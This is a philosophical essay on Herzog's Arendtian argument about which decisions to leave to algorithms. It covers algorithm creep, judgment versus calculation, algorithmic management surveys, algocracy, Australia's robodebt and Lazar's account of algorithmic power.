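A program that answers well can also make it harder to notice that nobody is responsible. The AI pioneer Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, an early program that could mimic a therapist, and was shocked by the intimate details people shared with it. Today's models respond to far more of what people tell them. The woman in the example may feel that somebody has heard her complaint about the rule, although no one at the council knows about it.

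### Whether calculation can replace judgment

In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), Weizenbaum drew on Arendt and warned against reducing rationality to "logicality". Arendt had written about the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, and was struck by how officials assigned percentages to the risks of their plans. In her view, they "did not judge; they calculated". Herzog takes up Weizenbaum's worry that technical models of conflict leave no room for interests and values that cannot be measured on one scale.

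A rival Arendtian view, not developed in answer to Herzog, is that calculation cannot replace judgment because it always depends on judgment. Cooking is a good example. Herzog calls a recipe an algorithm, but Weizenbaum accepted this only if cooking had a perfectly unambiguous language and all cooks were alike. A person who reads "add a dash of salt" knows roughly what to do, but an engineer who builds a cake machine has to decide how many grams to add, when and where. The machine then repeats these decisions, and a person has to judge whether the cake is any good.

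This view also relies on Arendt's account of prejudice as an old judgment, once based on experience, that people keep without re-examining. Everyone needs prejudices, because nobody has time to judge everything afresh. A program's results are similar, since they rest on earlier judgments about data and categories that are not re-examined when the program runs. The danger is that people use opaque tools without reflecting on them. The remedy is for developers to disclose which judgments they made and which data they chose, which matters more than tracing every step inside a neural network. Ziarek lists similar choices that companies and agencies could explain but often withhold from public debate, including which problem the program is meant to solve and how they expressed it mathematically.

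Delphi, a research program that answered moral questions, shows why such disclosure is useful. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments by paid online workers. On new cases, it gave the "correct" answer, meaning the one that agreed with the workers, 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the language model GPT-3. Anyone who does not know what "correct" meant could easily mistake the score for a measure of moral insight. Delphi also answered that it was wrong to kill "a tyrant" but okay to kill "a Tyrant". Capitalization would rarely change the answers of today's models in this way, but users still need to know whose judgments a model learned from.

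This view is right that people always judge at some stage, but for Herzog's purposes it matters who judges and whom they talk to. If a software team decided three years ago how to count overtime, its judgment has replaced a conversation that a clerk and an applicant could have had today. Disclosure would let the applicant find out what the team decided, but she would still need someone willing to reopen the question.

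### Interpreting algorithms together

Longo (2025), in *Algorithmically mediated judgment*, also rejects the idea that algorithms eliminate human judgment, but for a different reason. Longo argues that people still form judgments, but do so through a view of themselves and the world that algorithms shape. Longo's example is ADHD content on TikTok, where the videos that the algorithm promotes become part of users' self-understanding and of public discussion.

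Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, develop this view without citing Herzog. They criticise the idea that an algorithm's political meaning is hidden in its code, as if in a black box. They compare it to a mistake described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and asks where the university is. For Longo and Kudina, political meaning arises when people see what an algorithm does, talk about it and judge it, which they can do without reading the code.

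Most of Longo and Kudina's examples involve people who asked ChatGPT to describe them. One blogger found that the result "sounded like me without being about me". A writer who asked for an image of his life had to explain that he was not a photographer, and felt he was negotiating his own portrait. Reddit users compared their descriptions, and one said that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" was "basically everyone on Reddit". This remark supports Herzog's complaint that such profiles miss the individual. It also supports Longo and Kudina, because the users noticed the problem themselves and discussed it with each other.

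These examples are weak evidence that people can contest algorithmic decisions. They come from a small number of people who chose to ask for a description and share it, and nobody's job or flat depended on the result. Sharing a flattering portrait may also have little to do with judgment. *Putting the Social in Social Media* (Blog of the APA, 2025) cites Arendt's worry that people in modern society come to value politics partly for the social status it can confer, and a thread of compliments from a chatbot could also confer status.

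The gig workers whom Longo and Kudina mention briefly are a better example, because their income is at stake. Some have worked out how to game the surge pricing of ride-share companies, although they have never seen Uber's algorithm. Longo and Kudina take this as a sign of political understanding, which for them means knowing how to evaluate, contest and repurpose what an algorithm does. Herzog would call it manipulation. Both can be right, since drivers who manipulate the pricing program may still reason with each other about it. When they do, the program gives them something to talk about, like the table in Arendt's image of the common world. Herzog's claim that there is no common world where algorithms make decisions is therefore too strong. But the drivers' discussion does not give them a say in the price.

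Ziarek is much more pessimistic about the common world, arguing that surveillance, secrecy and automated profiling destroy people's sense of a shared reality. Ziarek calls the result "digital worldlessness". The drivers, for example, may not find out that they have a grievance in common if the app shows each of them a different fare and they never meet. Yet Ziarek also points to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and Data 4 Black Lives, which use data and storytelling to organise against the harms of these systems. So people can still act together in response to algorithms, though they may need an organisation to bring them together.

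Herzog could accept much of this. Her article leaves room for "fruitful collaboration" between people and algorithms, and even for processes in which they shape each other. She suggests that software could collect individual judgments on an issue and reveal the *sensus communis*, or common sense, about it, as long as people then interpret the results themselves. Longo and Kudina give a reason for caution. They read Arendt's common sense as the imagined standpoint of others, which no collection of actual opinions can provide. A program could sort ten thousand comments on a plan to cut a bus route and show a council where commuters, parents and shopkeepers disagree. The councillors would have more standpoints to consider, but they would still have to imagine what the cut means for someone who starts work at six in the morning, and then explain their decision to her.

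## Which decisions to leave to algorithms

Herzog has two practical worries about the spread of algorithms. People may hand over too many decisions overall, and they may use algorithms for questions that do not suit them. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, she calls this gradual spread "algorithm creep".

### How algorithms spread

Each decision to introduce a program can look harmless. Suppose one department of a town council uses software to plan shifts, another to distribute cases and another to rank repairs, and each saves one weekly meeting. No manager sees how many meetings have disappeared across the council, and Herzog suspects that the people making these choices may fail to coordinate. Bringing the meetings back may also be far harder than dropping them, because after a few years the employees who knew how to run them have left and the council has budgeted everyone else's time for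 other work.

Better coordination between departments might not be enough to save a worthwhile meeting. A weekly meeting might cost a department €400 in staff time and produce €300 worth of improvements in its work. If the practice people get in deciding things together is worth another €200 to the town, the meeting is worth keeping. But a manager who looks only at her own budget will cancel it, even if she knows what the other departments are doing. We can't really put a price on democratic habits, but the problem exists whenever part of the benefit goes to people outside the department.

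Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated systems too much "automation bias". Herzog worries that people will give up responsibility and go with "what the computer said", even if the program should only assist them. This makes creep hard to notice, because a person still officially makes every decision. If staff confirm 98% of a program's recommendations, the program may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. An office could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff catch.

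### Three questions to ask first

Herzog turns each of Arendt's concepts into a question for deciding whether a task suits an algorithm. For plurality, she asks whether it is appropriate to treat people according to predefined categories, or whether their differences matter too much. For natality, she asks whether the existing pattern should continue. For judgment, she asks whether people have settled the goal and know what would count as success.

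Chess is an easy case. All bishops move the same way, so a program loses nothing by treating them as members of a category. The players want the rules to stay the same during the game, and nobody disputes what checkmate is. Only the rules have to stay fixed, so a program may still find moves that no one has played before.

Herzog treats social work as a hard case. A man of 58 might owe four months' rent. The office's questionnaire has boxes for debt, illness, addiction and unemployment, but nowhere to record that he gave up his job to care for his mother and has not opened a letter since she died. If the office moved people with rent arrears to cheaper flats in the past, a program trained on its records would probably recommend the same for him. But he may care more about staying near the neighbours who knew his mother. Herzog says a social worker should reflect with each person on what the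 help is meant to achieve. She also warns that categories can impose value judgments, for example if the form counts his years as a carer as years of doing nothing.

A language model could read the man's whole story, but he would still have to work out what he wants, and someone at the office would have to commit to helping him get it.

His case also includes easy decisions. If he qualifies for a rent subsidy, software can calculate the amount, so the three questions are more useful for single steps than for whole professions. Herzog draws here on "Truth and Politics", where Arendt insists that some facts, such as Germany's invasion of Belgium, are not a matter of opinion. Software can contain such facts, and Herzog thinks political agents should use pocket calculators. But she adds that few facts are as clear as mathematical laws, and that people have to judge which ones are relevant. In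 this case, software can add up the man's income, but a person has to decide whether money from his sister counts as income.

The answers provide pro tanto reasons for or against using an algorithm, meaning that other reasons can outweigh them. Herzog mentions emergencies, where speed may matter more. If a flood makes 2,000 people homeless overnight, a program that assigns beds by family size is better than talking at length with each of them about how they would like to live.

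A task can pass all three tests and still be one that people have reason to keep. Two friends playing chess do not want a program to choose their moves, even though it would choose better ones. Software may plan nurses' shifts very well, but the nurses may still lose their meeting. A manager who asks only whether a program can do the job will miss this, which is why Herzog also needs her argument about creep.

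She adds that people cannot let algorithms decide where algorithms belong. A council could ask a language model for advice on this, and the advice might be good. But if the councillors adopted it without discussing it, they would be giving up the decision that Herzog most wants people to make themselves.

### Rules, standards and groups

Herzog discusses a simpler guideline from the legal scholar Danielle Citron. A rule fixes in advance what happens in a given situation, while a standard requires an official to consider the circumstances. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules make decisions predictable, but standards make it easier to decide unusual cases fairly. Since algorithms apply rules, Citron concludes that "decisions best addressed with standards should not be automated".

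Herzog agrees, but the reasoning does not fit machine learning as she describes it, and fits language models even less. A model can assess whether 45 miles per hour was reasonable on a foggy road near a school, even if nobody wrote a rule about fog. The case against automating standards must therefore depend on who ought to make such decisions and be accountable for them.

Herzog thinks Citron's guideline is incomplete because it leaves out the alternative to the algorithm. A single official may use discretion for private gain, so Herzog often prefers a diverse group whose members try to achieve an enlarged mentality together.

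Discussing every case in a group would take much more staff time. If one official needs 20 minutes per case, 60 cases take 20 hours, but a group of five that discusses each case for 20 minutes uses 100 hours of staff time. An office could apply rules to most cases and reserve the group for those that do not fit, but somebody would have to identify those cases. A program might overlook the man with the unopened letters because his form looks ordinary. A right to ask for the group would help, although he might not learn about it if the office told him by letter. The group's members also have to be equals in practice, which is difficult if one of them writes the others' references.

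*The Automated Administrative State*, which Citron later co-wrote, argues more broadly that expertise and nimbleness justify the authority of government agencies, so an agency that hands both over to software weakens the case for its own existence. The article accepts that agencies need modern technology, but supports only tools that strengthen the grounds of their legitimacy. This is stricter than Herzog's position, which gives a pro tanto reason against algorithmic decisions that a large enough gain in speed or fairness can outweigh.

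### Who gets the time that software saves

One objection to Herzog's argument is that automation gives people more time for one another. If software plans the shifts, a nurse may get home early enough to join a tenants' association. Herzog calls this a valid point and hopes that algorithms will free people in this way. But she fears that employers will adopt them to cut costs, and that this will remove occasions for people to meet as equals.

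Herzog gives the example of street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal with the public directly. A team of them meets every day to distribute tasks and discuss cases, until a program that allocates the tasks replaces the meeting. If eight people met for half an hour each morning, the program saves 20 hours a week. Their managers can give each of them two and a half hours a week for longer visits to clients, or they can cut half a post. If they bought the program to save money, they will probably cut the half post.

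Even if the officials keep the time they save, they lose an occasion to compare notes, because the program just gives each of them a list of cases. In the meeting, one of them might have mentioned that several clients had missed their morning appointments, and another might have noticed the same thing. They could then have asked whether clients should have to come to the office at all.

Herzog doubts that software will take over executives' decisions. She expects the middle and lower ranks to lose the most, along with people who depend on understaffed public services. Deciding together would then become "a privilege for the few".

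How much the officials lose depends on what their meeting was like. If the head of the team used it to read out a list of assignments, the program has replaced very little. An office with a good meeting could also keep it and have the program propose the routine assignments beforehand, so that the team can spend the half hour on the cases that worry them.

### What surveys of workers and managers show

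In what researchers call algorithmic management, software takes over managers' tasks, such as assigning work or evaluating performance. Herzog predicts that this reduces shared decisions at work and that people lower in the hierarchy lose more. Researchers could test both predictions.

The largest recent survey comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). According to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, 70,316 people from all EU member states answered it in 2024 and 2025. The JRC (2026) found that algorithmic management is associated with lower autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress, though the results differ between practices. This fits Herzog's concerns, but an association does not prove that the software caused the difference. Companies may have introduced it mainly in warehouses and call centres, where workers already had little autonomy.

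None of these findings shows whether colleagues talk less or decide fewer things together. A lorry driver may lose the freedom to choose her route and still discuss working conditions with other drivers every evening, while an office worker may keep full control of her tasks and never hear what anyone else is doing. In a December policy brief, the JRC (2025) said there was still little evidence on how these technologies affect work organisation. To test Herzog's claim directly, researchers would have to follow teams before and after they start using an allocation program, and record how often they meet and what they decide.

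The evidence on who benefits is mixed. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Many thought that algorithmic management tools had improved their decisions and job satisfaction, but they also reported unclear accountability, trouble following the tools' logic and inadequate protection of workers' health. In France, 40% of the managers worked for firms that used software to evaluate workers' performance, compared with 27% in Italy and 11% in Japan. Managers plausibly gain while the people below them lose autonomy, although Herzog expected the middle ranks, to which the surveyed managers belong, to lose as well.

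*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which some participants had an AI manager and others a human one. The researchers found no significant differences in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. In their survey, however, most people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The experiment provides little evidence about Herzog's concern, because people on Mechanical Turk usually work alone and have no team meetings to lose.

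An argument by Kate Vredenburgh explains how such a loss could occur. As Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar (2022) summarise it in *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI*, opaque algorithms at work are bad in themselves when they prevent workers from understanding why their workplace is organised as it is. The control over information that managers gain and the isolation of workers matter more than the software's technical complexity. This supports Herzog's example, since officials who see only their own cases cannot know what they would have to discuss.

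### Algocracy and the loss of participation

Herzog compares algorithm creep with a scenario that John Danaher analysed in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher defines "algocracy" as a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and thereby limit how people can take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Because the state can coerce citizens, in his view they must be able to examine the factors a program uses to catch tax evaders, even if they know it is reliable.

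Danaher thinks this threat can "sneak up on us" because people adopt each system for good reasons. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores goods wherever there is space. This reduces waste, but very different products end up side by side, so workers need the software to find anything.

In an older warehouse, the staff could have argued about whether cookbooks belonged with the novels or next to the saucepans. Danaher's standard of legitimacy does not apply here because nobody was coercing citizens, but Herzog's argument does, and would even if every worker understood the algorithm perfectly. However, Danaher explains much better than Herzog why it is worse to keep a formula for calculating taxes secret than a plan for arranging shelves.

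He is also more explicit about the drawbacks of resisting algorithms. Algorithms may help an understaffed tax office find evasion, and they may be fairer than officials with implicit biases. He considers several ways of keeping people involved, from human review to integrating humans with machines, but doubts that any would be enough on its own.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the violations of rights and duties that result from it, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. The article therefore calls for a new explanation of what is wrong with algocracy. Herzog's argument is a possible starting point because it does not depend on opacity, but it would need a further step to show that a decision made without a meeting between people lacks authority.

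### Means, goals and the people outside the room

Herzog's questions about patterns and goals closely resemble two conditions from political science. König and Wenzelburger (2020), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, argue that algorithms can help with political decisions if the objectives are relatively clear and stable, and if similar situations occur often enough to learn from. Abortion law meets neither condition. People disagree about what the problem is, so there are no correct answers to train a program on. König and Wenzelburger, who also cite Arendt, conclude that algorithms have no place in setting a society's goals but may help choose the means.

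König and Wenzelburger think the best uses of algorithms are in administration. A 2018 report listed more than 30 algorithmic systems in New Zealand's ministries and agencies, for tasks such as forecasting demand for services and finding tax fraud. Herzog's case meeting is also administrative, and it shows why the line between goals and means is hard to draw there. Parliament may have decided that people with rent arrears should get help, but the officials still have to find out what would help the man with the unopened letters. König and Wenzelburger partly concede this when they say someone has to choose exactly what a program should optimise.

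Their account, unlike Herzog's, includes democratic procedures that give citizens equal rights to take part, contest a decision and reverse it later. Colleagues who talk as equals over coffee have no such rights, and their employer can ignore whatever they agree on.

Critics of the "algocratic shortcut" also start from democratic procedure. They draw on the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who holds that citizens govern themselves only if they can accept the laws they obey as at least reasonable on reflection. Lafont objects to shortcuts that require blind deference to others, such as experts or a small group of randomly selected citizens. The critics extend her objection to algorithms. An example of such deference is the Australian government's "robodebt" program, which in 2016 began demanding money from people who had received social security. The algorithm was flawed, and many people did not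 owe the amounts demanded. They collected their stories under the hashtag #NotMyDebt and brought a class action, which led to a settlement worth AU$1.2 billion.

This case shows a gap in Herzog's example of the officials. If a team at the Australian agency had met every morning, someone might have noticed the error earlier, but the people who received the demands would not have been at the meeting. A practice among equals can exclude the people its decisions affect most, and Herzog's suggestion of a diverse group only helps if the group includes some of them.

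Even inviting citizens may not be enough. In 2019, citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester discussed AI decisions, but the organisers framed the topic as a trade-off between explaining decisions and making them accurately. The jurors could meet as equals and exchange views, but they could not settle whether a decision should be automated at all. Critics of the shortcut add that when people do question the goals, someone has to be obliged to listen. Herzog adds the question of where citizens would learn to question goals, since someone who has never had a say at work may find it hard to speak up in a jury.

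### Who may decide to use an algorithm

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) is more favourable to algorithmic power than the other theorists. His "Algorithmic City" is the network of social relations that people conduct through platforms, messaging apps, AI systems and similar software. The companies behind this software can determine what people are able to do to each other. For instance, Meta made it impossible for users in one virtual world to get close enough to grope other people's avatars, rather than only forbidding it.

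Lazar does not want to eliminate this power, because people benefit from the software and someone has to protect them from one another. He argues that the power is justified only if it serves the right ends, follows proper procedures and is held by people with the authority to exercise it. He thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, often does well on ends and procedures. But it lacks authority, because the company set it up unilaterally and the users never authorised it.

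Lazar's account covers social media, which Herzog leaves out. It does not cover programs that only advise a judge or a child welfare office, because these do not mediate between people. Herzog says more about such programs. The two theories overlap in the workplace, since Lazar includes software that monitors or manages employees.

Suppose the nurses on a ward vote by a large majority to let a program plan their shifts. They have authorised it themselves, so Lazar's question about authority has a good answer. Herzog would still see a reason against it, because the nurses are giving up a regular occasion for deciding things together. Her reason is only pro tanto, so other reasons, such as more sleep and fewer quarrels over Christmas shifts, may outweigh it. The nurses could also limit the risk of creep by adopting the program for six months and setting a date to meet and decide whether to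 keep it.
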